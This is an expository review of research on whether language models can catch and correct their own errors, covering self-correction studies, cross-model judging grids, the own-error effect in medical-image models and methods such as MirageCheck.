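GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than the reverse. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, its accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of those options. The wording of the request mattered a lot for Llama 2. Its accuracy in mathematics after one review was 58.0 percent when the researchers asked it to verify whether its answer was correct, and 43.5 percent with a different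 wording.

Falling accuracy does not prove that a model can't detect its own errors. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

accuracy after review = A · (1 − h) + (1 − A) · r

Accuracy rises only if r / h is greater than A / (1 − A). GPT-4 starts at 95.5 percent, so to improve it must repair wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If it repaired half of its wrong answers and spoiled only 3 percent of its right ones, its accuracy would still fall to 94.9 percent. To repair an answer, the model must also find the right one after noticing the error, so r can be well below the catch rate.

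Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of these to the answer key. If the researcher stops the process as soon as an answer is right, the model cannot spoil it, so h is zero. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9 to 84.3 percent in mathematics. In other cases, the model received some of its instructions only at the review stage. One published method raised the score on a sentence-writing task from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better first request, the model scored 81.8 on its first answer and fell to 75.1 after self-correction.

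They also tested a method in which three copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Using nine responses, it raised accuracy in mathematics from 76.7 to 83.0 percent, but taking the most common answer among nine independent attempts gave 88.2 percent. Saunders and colleagues found something similar with summaries. Their larger models could use a good critique to improve a summary, but writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked better.

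*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this research up to May 2024 and found no major study in which a model without special training reliably corrected its own answers to general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside help, such as running code, and after training on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples.

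Kamoi and colleagues conclude in their survey that the main weakness is the feedback, since models usually revised well when given reliable criticism. They therefore recommend measuring error detection directly instead of inferring it from the final answers. The negative results in these studies apply to chatbots from 2023 and early 2024, which are now old.

### Models trained to reason at length

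Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to train models to reason at length before answering. The models often check their work as they reason. Some developers also train models specifically to check their work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to find and fix problems in its own mathematical proofs. Its developers had to add a second check on the model's criticisms, because some of the problems it reported did not exist. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions. They also became better at checking another model's solutions, so the training did more than teach each model about its own habits.

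Even when accuracy is high after such training, the catch rate can be very low. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports how two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), judged their first solutions to competition problems.

| Problem set | Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
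| MATH500 | 8 billion | 266 of 295 (90.2%) | 135 of 205 (65.9%) | 78.0% |
| MATH500 | 70 billion | 385 of 385 (100%) | 15 of 115 (13.0%) | 56.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 8 billion | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 22 of 29 (75.9%) | 78.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 70 billion | 21 of 21 (100%) | 3 of 19 (15.8%) | 57.9% |

The larger model solved more problems but rejected very few of its wrong solutions. Saunders and colleagues found that self-criticism improved with size, but their critics had to assume that an answer was flawed, while these models had to decide whether it was. A model that accepts nearly everything does badly only at the second task. The smaller model made the opposite mistake on a harder set, AIME 2024. It rejected all 30 of its solutions, including the only right one, so its catch rate was 100 percent.

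Other studies look at the checking models do within their reasoning. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined reflection, meaning what models write after they first reach a possible answer. Models wrote more reflection on easier problems than on harder ones, where errors are more common. They may also check their work before reaching that first answer, which the study would not count as reflection.

In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), four reasoning models tried to solve Japanese riddles, and the researchers searched the reasoning behind each wrong answer for the right one. They found it in the reasoning for 5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview's wrong answers and 39 percent of Grok 4's. The search only matched words, so the models may have mentioned some of these right answers without seriously considering them.

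In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to supply new test questions without copying existing ones. Reasoning models showed no advantage: reflecting on a failed attempt raised their share of acceptable questions by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 11.1 points for other models. The experiment had only 64 sessions, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Of 567 attempts after reflection, 85 percent repeated the original type of failure. In one case, o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying while choosing a question that broke it.

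### What a low catch rate leaves open

The 70-billion-parameter model may have accepted 87 percent of its wrong MATH500 solutions because it accepts nearly everything. Its errors may also be harder to detect, since it had already solved most of the easy problems. Or it may have particular trouble detecting its own errors. Testing the model only on its own answers isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Its acceptance rate for right solutions isn't enough either, because a model that accepts all of them may be lenient or good at recognising them. So Jin and colleagues also gave each judge wrong answers by other models.

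In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged individual steps in solutions to very hard mathematics problems by all three models. Gemini had its lowest catch rate on its own errors. GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's errors, so they were probably difficult to find in general, rather than ones to which Gemini was especially blind. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at solving the problems, caught a larger share of its own errors than of the other two models' errors.

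Comparing a model's own errors with those of only one other model can still mislead. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised 17.3 percent of its own flawed reasoning and 44.1 percent of another model's. Excluding trials in which it reached no verdict, the figures are about 20 and 49 percent. *RiddleBench* attributes the gap to the model's bias towards confirming its own work. The other model's mistakes may also have been more obvious, and having a third model judge both sets could have tested this.

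Comparing how a model judges its own errors and other wrong answers also requires both to be on the same questions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a model on wrong answers it had not written. The model accepted 31 percent of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11 percent of clearly wrong answers on the right topic, and 2 percent of answers to unrelated questions. It accepted about 60 percent of its own errors, a figure implied by the published measures of how well it told its own right and wrong answers apart and how far it leaned towards "yes". But a model's own errors occur only on questions it got wrong, while a researcher can attach someone else's wrong answer to a question the model knows the answer to, which makes the error much easier to reject.

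## Judging the errors of weaker and stronger models

A researcher can remove that mismatch by giving several models the same questions and having every model judge every model's answers. The results form a grid, with a row for each judge, a column for each generator and a catch rate in each cell.

### How to read a grid

The catch rates below are invented.

| Judge | Weak model's errors | Middling model's errors | Strong model's errors |
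|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Middling model | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Strong model | 80% | 65% | 45% |

Each row gives one judge's results across generators, and every judge catches fewer errors as the generator gets stronger. Within a column, the judges assess the same wrong answers, so any difference must come from the judges. The stronger judges catch more of every generator's errors.

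The cells from top left to bottom right show how each model judges its own errors. No model in this grid treats its own errors differently, since each step down the table adds 15 points in every column. The strong model looks lenient with itself because it catches only 45 percent of its own errors, fewer than it catches of anyone else's, but the other two judges also have their lowest catch rates in that column. The weak model seems strict with itself because its errors are the easiest for every judge. An own-error effect would appear as a diagonal cell lower than the 15-point pattern predicts, and Jin and colleagues designed their statistical model to find such cells.

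Each cell in a grid of generators and judges needs many wrong answers, but good generators make few errors. In Jain and colleagues' grid, which covers feedback on student programs, GPT-4 produced 123 invalid pieces of feedback and Claude 3 Opus produced 40. If a judge catches 25 percent of 40 errors, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

### Fifteen judges and fifteen generators

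Zhou and colleagues built a much larger grid with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model gave 64 answers to each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions from MMLU-Pro (a college-level multiple-choice test) and 901 questions that require reasoning about a text or a set of statements. The judges saw eight of each model's answers to each question, four right and four wrong where possible. They wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

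The fall in Qwen2.5-72B's catch rate from 68 to 17 percent comes from this grid. Nearly every judge showed the same general decline in all three subjects. The judges accepted most of the correct answers from every generator, usually more than 70 percent, and close to 100 percent from the strongest ones. They therefore accepted more answers, both right and wrong, from better generators.

Such a decline could arise because strong and weak models get different questions wrong, even if their mistakes are equally obvious. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of errors on easy questions and 30 percent on hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A weak generator gets 50 percent of the easy questions and 75 percent of the hard ones wrong, and the judge catches half of the generator's errors. A strong generator gets 5 percent of the easy questions and 45 percent of the hard ones wrong.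 The judge catches 35 percent of the strong generator's errors, because 90 percent of them are on hard questions.

Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by calculating catch rates only on questions that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. They also took one wrong answer per question from each generator, so no generator's errors were concentrated on particular questions. The remaining decline must therefore come from the answers, not the mix of questions.

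This filter is likely to let through questions whose answer key is wrong, because every generator that solves such a question correctly appears to fail. A judge that accepts the correct solution then appears to have missed an error. This would happen more often with strong generators, since weak ones are more likely to make a real mistake on the same question. It could exaggerate the decline, but questions with wrong keys would have to make up a large part of the filtered set to explain a fall of 51 points.

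### What strong models' errors look like

Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. A strong model might count 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and answer 41. The right answer is 33, because the model counted the eight multiples of 12 twice, but both of its counts and its addition are correct. A weaker model might write 25 + 16 = 31, or work out 41 and then give 14 as its answer. A judge can reject either of these without understanding the question.

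Zhou and colleagues saw this difference in individual examples. Weak generators contradicted themselves, while strong generators often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. To check this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4.1-mini look through wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These surface faults became less common as the generators became more capable.

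This is good evidence that strong and weak models make different kinds of errors, but weaker evidence that the difference explains the catch rates. The analysis compares generators, so it doesn't show that judges rejected particular answers because of surface faults. It would be more convincing to compare the catch rates for one generator's wrong answers with and without such faults. GPT-4.1-mini may also miss contradictions in a strong model's fluent writing for the same reason the judges do.

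Saunders and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2022, reporting that critics wrote fewer helpful critiques of larger models' answers.

### When a stronger judge helps little

Models that solved more problems themselves were generally better at judging. But when Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems by the average success rate of all 15 models, this relationship varied with the difficulty of the problems.

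On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40 to 50 percent of the time, the judge's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its own success rate. On hard problems it levelled off. Among problems with an average success rate of 20 to 30 percent, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70 percent. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracies on them differed by about 10 points. A judge that can solve a problem may still overlook a subtle mistake in another model's solution.

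Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, which works poorly on problems they can't solve. Zhou and colleagues examined the correct answers that GPT-4o rejected. On hard problems, 39 percent of these rejections involved a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. On some hard multiple-choice questions, judges did worse than a coin toss. In an extreme case, a judge that always picks a wrong option out of three and accepts only answers that match its own would reject every correct answer. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the two wrong options, it would accept half of them, so its balanced accuracy would be 25 percent.

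The generator's strength also limits what a better judge can achieve. One common use of a judge is to discard the answers it rejects. Let A be the generator's accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and c its catch rate. Then

accuracy of the accepted answers = A · s / (A · s + (1 − A) · (1 − c))

If a generator is right half of the time, and a judge accepts 90 percent of its correct answers and catches 68 percent of its errors, then 74 percent of the accepted answers are correct, an improvement of 24 points. If the generator is right 90 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 95 percent of its correct answers and catches 17 percent of its errors, the improvement is only about 1 point. Doubling the share of errors caught would raise the improvement to about 3 points.

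Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters. The difference shrank on very easy or very hard problems and with strong generators. In these cases a small judge could replace a large one, but only because neither improved accuracy by more than about 10 points. Weaker generators benefited more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 points. Across whole subjects, filtering usually closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

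A larger judge may accept more wrong answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that among 21 models, larger judges were more accurate overall but often accepted a larger share of wrong answers. Whether that share rose or fell with size depended partly on whether the judge and generator belonged to the same model family.

Most of Zhou and colleagues' judges reasoned only briefly. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length also caught fewer errors by stronger generators. But these two models caught more errors as problems became easier, while the other judges showed no consistent trend.

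### Three leading models of 2025 marking one another

*Hard2Verify* tested judges on solutions written by much stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the researchers kept 200 of these solutions. Fifty-two annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, marked all 1,860 steps. Marking one solution took an average of 90 minutes, and reviewing it took another hour. The annotators found 780 wrong steps, and only 42 solutions had none.

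A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound, so one early mistake can produce ten wrong steps. A judge that catches the early mistake can mark all ten correctly, but if it misses that mistake it will probably accept all ten. The catch rate for steps therefore depends heavily on whether the judge catches the first mistake in each of the 158 faulty solutions.

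The researchers tested 29 judges, including the three generators. The table shows four of the judges. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published averages.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Faulty solutions rejected | First mistake located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 148 of 158 | 107 of 158 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 143 of 158 | 81 of 158 |
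| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 93 of 158 | 38 of 158 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 32 of 158 | 10 of 158 |

GPT-5 rejected 94 percent of the faulty solutions but located the first mistake in only 68 percent. In the other 41 solutions it rejected, it objected either to a sound step or to a later mistake. A test that scores only the verdict on the whole answer counts all 148 rejections as successes, although those 41 would be much less helpful to somebody who needs to repair the solution.

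The weaker judges failed mainly by accepting nearly everything. One of them, Seed-OSS-36B, approved a step in which Gemini claimed that an equation held in general after proving it for only one value. Giving judges more time to reason helped. For gpt-oss-120B, the harmonic mean of the two rates for steps, which is low if either rate is low, rose from 61 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 75 percent at the highest. But taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made no meaningful difference.

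When the three generators judged their own and one another's errors, GPT-5 and Gemini both caught Gemini's errors least often, as with the strong model's errors in the invented grid. All three caught Claude's errors most often, so Claude's relatively high catch rate on its own errors doesn't show that it is good at self-criticism.

Gemini may still be somewhat lenient with itself. It accepted 92.9 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1 percent of those in GPT-5's, which could mean that it favours its own way of writing a proof or that it finds GPT-5's proofs harder to follow. The results would show that Gemini is lenient with its own errors only if its catch rate dropped more than GPT-5's when both models judged Gemini's errors instead of GPT-5's. Even then, GPT-5 being lenient with its own errors could explain the difference, so the comparison also needs other judges.

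Part of the difference may also come from the problems rather than from the way each model goes wrong. Of Claude's 72 solutions, 68 contained errors, compared with 90 of the 128 from GPT-5 and Gemini together. Claude's errors therefore probably include many on problems that the other two could solve, while their own errors are concentrated on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues matched the questions between generators before comparing catch rates, but the comparison in *Hard2Verify* has no such control.

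### Solving a question and judging an answer to it

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the intuitive idea that a judge does better on questions it can answer itself. It used 11 judges and 21 tasks, including mathematics, writing and the subjects in MMLU-Pro. The judges marked answers by three models, Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 percent on the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly, compared with 33 percent on those it had got wrong. This large gap may be misleading, because a question that one model can answer is probably easy for the others too, so most of the answers to it are correct. Judges that tend to accept answers will do well on such questions even if being able to solve them doesn't help. On average, the 11 judges accepted between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were correct.

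Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between solving a question and correctly judging an answer to it, after allowing for whether the answer was right. In their three main sets of questions, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. They call this a weak link, although a correlation of this size can still matter. If a judge solves half of the questions and gives the right verdict on half, a simple correlation of 0.28 would mean that its verdicts are right on 64 percent of the questions it solved and 36 percent of the others.

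Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60 percent when judging wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions, even though they had answered those questions correctly themselves.

The weak correlation is across different questions for the same model. When Lin and colleagues compared models, they found the same trend as Zhou and colleagues, that better solvers are generally better judges. Both findings can hold because one model can be a better judge than another by being more capable overall, even if solving a particular question doesn't help it much in judging answers to that question.

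Lin and colleagues also gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The correlations rose by 0.35 on average. This is expected because a judge that compares every answer with its own will be right mostly when its own answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. If a judge's own answer is wrong, the reference can make it reject a correct answer or accept another model's identical mistake.

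Jain and colleagues also found that a model's general ability, as measured by its position on a public chatbot leaderboard, did not predict how much invalid feedback it would catch. All 14 of their judges also served as generators. Human experts had marked the feedback of six generators, but these had similar success rates, between 86.5 and 95.4 percent, so we can learn little from the results about the effect of generator strength.

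It does show how much judges can disagree about the same feedback. The experts found 92.8 percent of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2 to 97.6 percent. A developer who relied on a single judge could have concluded that the model was poor or nearly perfect, depending on the judge.

A majority vote of the judges caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges considered invalid raised this to 30.9 percent, while still accepting 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. If 14 judges each caught 25 percent of the invalid feedback independently, at least four of them would flag about 48 percent of it. The actual 30.9 percent suggests that the judges mostly missed the same cases, much as Eckhardt and Lee's result would predict.

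### Can the judge oversee a stronger model?

In the grid by Zhou and colleagues, a judge that catches 68 percent of a small model's errors could catch only 17 percent of a stronger model's. A test on weak models' errors therefore does not establish that a judge can oversee a stronger model. It can also exaggerate the benefit of paying for a better judge, because the difference between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as judges shrank as the generators improved.

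When a generator gets stronger, its errors on any given question become harder to detect, and it makes them on different questions. Zhou and colleagues' filter removes the second change to measure the first, but a judge in actual use faces both. This might not matter much for most of their judges, whose catch rates had no consistent relationship with difficulty. But their two judges that reason at length caught fewer errors on harder problems. A strong generator's errors are mostly on hard problems, so the filtered figures may be too optimistic for judges like these.

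Fewer errors can get through even when the judge's catch rate is lower, if the model makes fewer errors to begin with. If a small model is wrong on 60 out of 100 questions and the judge catches 68 percent of its errors, about 19 wrong answers remain. If a stronger model is wrong on 15 and the judge catches 17 percent, about 12 remain. The user is better off with the stronger model, but the judge has removed only two or three of its errors and is of little use if the rest are unacceptable.

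In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 largely failed to find the errors of two stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini. The paper nevertheless suggests that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the generator. When the three models judged their own solutions, on almost every problem they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a judge that accepted every step would match the generator's score, because it would be right about every correct step and wrong about the rest. A judge beats that score if the wrong steps it catches outnumber the correct steps it rejects, which can happen even when it overlooks most of the errors.

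More recent grids include newer models but cover a narrow subject. In *PROVE* (2026), several models, including GPT-5.4, judged four models' answers to questions about medical images. GPT-5.4 was the best judge, but judges were scored on how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones, so the results don't give a catch rate for each generator. Every model did worst when judging its own answers. A single generator with unusually convincing errors could not cause this, because it would lower every judge's results on that generator's answers. None of the grids described here includes the strongest models of October 2026.

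## Whether models miss their own errors more often than other models' errors

The pattern in *PROVE* suggests that models miss their own errors more often than other models' errors, but it doesn't show how much more often. Measuring the difference requires controlling for how lenient the judge is and how convincing the generator's errors are to any judge.

### Separating the own-error effect from leniency

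The usual method works with odds instead of percentages. The odds of acceptance are the chance that a judge accepts an answer divided by the chance that it rejects it, so an acceptance rate of 50 percent means odds of 1, and 80 percent means odds of 4. For wrong answers, a simple model is

odds of acceptance = (judge's leniency) × (how convincing the generator's errors are) × (own-error effect)

The last factor, the own-error effect, applies only when the judge and the generator are the same model. Suppose a judge accepts 50 percent of a typical generator's errors, so the odds are 1. Its own errors are more convincing, which doubles the odds for every judge, and the own-error effect then triples them. The odds that it accepts its own errors are therefore 6, or 86 percent. Without the own-error effect they would be 2, or 67 percent. So 17 of the 36 points between 50 and 86 percent come from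 errors that are more convincing to every judge.

A grid of two models can't separate these causes because it gives only four acceptance rates for five unknowns: an overall level, the difference in leniency, the difference in how convincing the errors are, and an own-error effect for each model. Three models give nine rates for eight unknowns, which is enough, and adding more models makes the estimate more reliable.

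### Six models and 20,394 wrong answers

In VeriMap, an experiment by Jin and colleagues, six models answered questions from five datasets of medical images, such as radiology scans and pathology slides. The models are small, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Three of them (MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision) are built for medicine. A separate model compared all six models' answers with the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with its marking in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

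The researchers then hid which model had written each answer and had all six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers, which gave 122,364 verdicts. The statistical model also accounted for some questions and answers being harder to judge than others.

On average, the judges accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers. The odds ratio in the table estimates the own-error effect, and a value of 1 would mean no effect. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They show how many percentage points more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

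| Judge | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 | 6 points | 13 points |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56% | 3.17 | 14 points | 13 points |
| Lingshu 7B | 67% | 2.32 | 19 points | 5 points |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 77% | 8.53 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 87% | 5.38 | 36 points | 10 points |
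| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 92% | 4.36 | 18 points | 8 points |

All six models were clearly more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own. If a judge would accept a certain wrong answer from another model 50 percent of the time, the smallest odds ratio raises this to about 70 percent for its own answer, and the largest to about 90 percent. The same ratios raise a 20 percent acceptance rate to 37 and 68 percent, and a 90 percent rate to 95 and 99 percent.

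These conversions apply to a single answer, and the effect on an overall acceptance rate is usually smaller. Suppose a judge would accept half of the wrong answers in a set 5 percent of the time and the other half 95 percent of the time, for an overall rate of 50 percent. An odds ratio of 8.53 raises the two halves to 31 and 99 percent, so the overall rate becomes 65 percent. A single answer with a 50 percent chance of acceptance would rise to 90 percent. The smaller experiment measured the change in the overall rate directly, and for wrong answers it averaged about 18 points across the six judges. MedGemma has by far the largest odds ratio but only a 13-point difference. The figures for single models are rough, though, because each judge saw only 100 of its own wrong answers in this experiment.

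The models' leniency toward errors varied at least as much as the own-error effect. Phi-4 accepted 46 percent of its own errors. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 92 percent of its own, and subtracting the 18 percentage points attributed to the own-error effect suggests that it would accept about three quarters of another model's errors. Replacing Phi-4's self-checks with checks by HuatuoGPT-Vision would avoid the own-error effect but probably let more errors through.

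### Is the effect specific to errors?

The judges also accepted their own right answers more often than other models' right answers, by about 10 points on average. Some of their tendency to miss their own errors more often may therefore be a general preference for their own output. Jin and colleagues found that this preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.2 to 12.0. Much of that difference comes from Gemma 4, for which it was 26 points. The other five models averaged about 3 points, and for Phi-4 and MedGemma the preference was slightly stronger for right answers.

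Both preferences could arise even if a judge doesn't recognise its own work. As in the plausibility argument, a judge that works out its own answer and compares it with the one given will tend to accept whatever it would have written itself, right or wrong.

Yes-or-no questions raise a further problem because all the wrong answers to one are essentially the same. A judge that made the same mistake will probably accept the wrong answer whichever model gave it, and one that knew the right answer will probably reject it. A judge's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while the other models' errors include many on questions it got right. The statistical model has a term for each combination of judge and question, which removes some of this difference but probably not all. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the judge not knowing the answer. A stricter test would use only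 questions the judge got wrong, and compare its verdicts on its own wrong answer and on a different wrong answer from another model.

The reason a model misses its own errors matters little to someone who relies on self-checking, since the errors go undetected regardless. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because hiding the author's name or rewording the answer won't help a model that lacks the knowledge to recognize the right answer.

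### Answering again without seeing the first answer

Jin and colleagues found that hiding a model's first answer did not help it catch its errors, though it should help if that answer misleads the judge. They asked each model the same question again in a new conversation, without its earlier answer. Among answers known to be wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0 percent of cases. When the researchers marked the new answers afresh, only 8.3 percent were right. Accepting an answer whenever the new one agreed with it let through 83 to 95 percent of errors, depending on the dataset, which was worse than asking for a verdict.

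The image influenced the judges' verdicts but hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, the judges still accepted 66.4 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4 percent of the right ones. The similar image may sometimes have shown the same condition, which would make this test less informative. Marking the relevant region of the original image didn't reliably help the judges either.

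Some of the judges' mistakes came from leniency. In 255 cases where Phi-4, the least lenient of the six judges, had accepted one answer, the researchers also asked it about a competing answer. It accepted both in 187 cases. Where the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

Giving the judges a fact that settles the question did help. In a small test with 40 images and five judges, the question was whether a marked region lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. The judges were correct in 48 percent of attempts without extra information, and in 57 percent when told the region's position along the axis the question asked about. When told its position along the other axis, which was true but irrelevant, they were correct in 44 percent.

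### MirageCheck and repeated self-correction

Jin and colleagues built a remedy on this result, called MirageCheck, which rechecks only the answers that a judge has accepted. Suppose a model has accepted its answer that a mass is in the left lung. It answers the question again without seeing this, and now says the right lung. The procedure then has three steps, each in a new conversation with the same model:

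- Contrast: without the image, the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the mass is on.
- Measure: the model sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
- Bind: the model reads the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports.

The acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer. The second answer only helps to decide what to look for, and doesn't count as a vote against the first.

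MirageCheck reduced the average false acceptance rate from just over 70 percent to between 40 and 45 percent (the published results by dataset and by model don't quite agree). Balanced accuracy rose from about 55 to about 60 percent, so the judges were still not very good. On one dataset, they rejected 31 percent of right answers, up from 15 percent. But rejecting as many extra answers at random lowered balanced accuracy, so the gain didn't come just from being stricter. The procedure needs about nine requests to the model for each answer. The researchers tested it only on each model's own answers, so it isn't clear whether it reduces the own-error effect or makes judges stricter with everyone's errors.

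False acceptances can also persist when a model uses its own verdicts to improve its answers. In another experiment, a model answered a question, judged its answer, and answered again after reading its verdict and explanation, for five rounds. Of the questions it first got wrong, it ended with a wrong answer it had accepted on 67 to 96 percent, depending on the dataset, and with a right answer on 1.5 to 5.9 percent. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent. The prompt may have contributed to this fall, because it asked for "a corrected answer" even if the verdict had been favourable.

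When MirageCheck supplied the verdicts, accuracy ended at 41.3 percent, almost exactly where it started. The judge accepted a wrong answer at least once in five rounds in 42.7 percent of initially wrong cases, down from 87.7 percent. So better verdicts prevented the decline but didn't lead to many corrections.

VeriMap is the most careful measurement of the own-error effect described here, but it covers only small models and medical images, which seem to be unusually difficult. Five models accepted between 22 and 34 percentage points more of their wrong answers on medical images than on everyday ones. The size of the effect could be quite different for a large model checking a proof or a computer program.

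### Judges from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks, including school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles, sudoku, and questions about science and general knowledge. They compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The main comparison used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

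Their main measure, verifier gain, is the improvement in accuracy from discarding the answers that a judge rejects:

verifier gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the generator's answers

The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and generally largest when they judged answers from other families. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The two families of strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers.

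Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already done most of the checking they can. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found signs of self-checking in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses an error on its first check is likely to miss it on a second.

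There are simpler reasons too. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can't gain more than 10 points from any judge. And when a strong model judges its own answers, it has to find a strong generator's errors, which are hard to detect, while the models from other families are weaker on average. The study averages over the generators in each group without adjusting for this, as VeriMap does. It is good evidence about which pairings work best in practice, but weaker evidence of an own-error effect.

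The groups are also less distinct than they sound. The DeepSeek models in the study are distilled, meaning that DeepSeek trained Qwen models on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model, but a Qwen model judging one of them still counts as judging across families. In a separate analysis of the effects of training, the study also counts a model before and after its final training as two families. Unrelated models might therefore differ more than the averages suggest.

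Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. But models of similar ability may write similar solutions, so this result too could partly reflect the strength of the generator.

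Judges improved results more in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Even in mathematics and logic, models gained little from judging their own answers.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Verifier gain is meant to predict how much results improve when a model keeps writing answers until the judge accepts one. In tests with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, it predicted the improvement well overall. But it can greatly overestimate the improvement when a model repeats the same error. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answers to the other half. A judge that accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones has a gain of 19 points, because 69 percent of the accepted answers are right. Yet asking the model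 for new answers can't improve the results, so the judge's rejections are useful only if someone else then answers the question.

Tan and colleagues studied self-consistent errors, which a model repeats when it answers the same question several times. A popular way to detect errors is to sample several answers and treat disagreement between them as a warning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this method ranked right answers above wrong ones 88 percent of the time when the errors varied between samples, and 46 percent of the time when they stayed the same, slightly worse than guessing.

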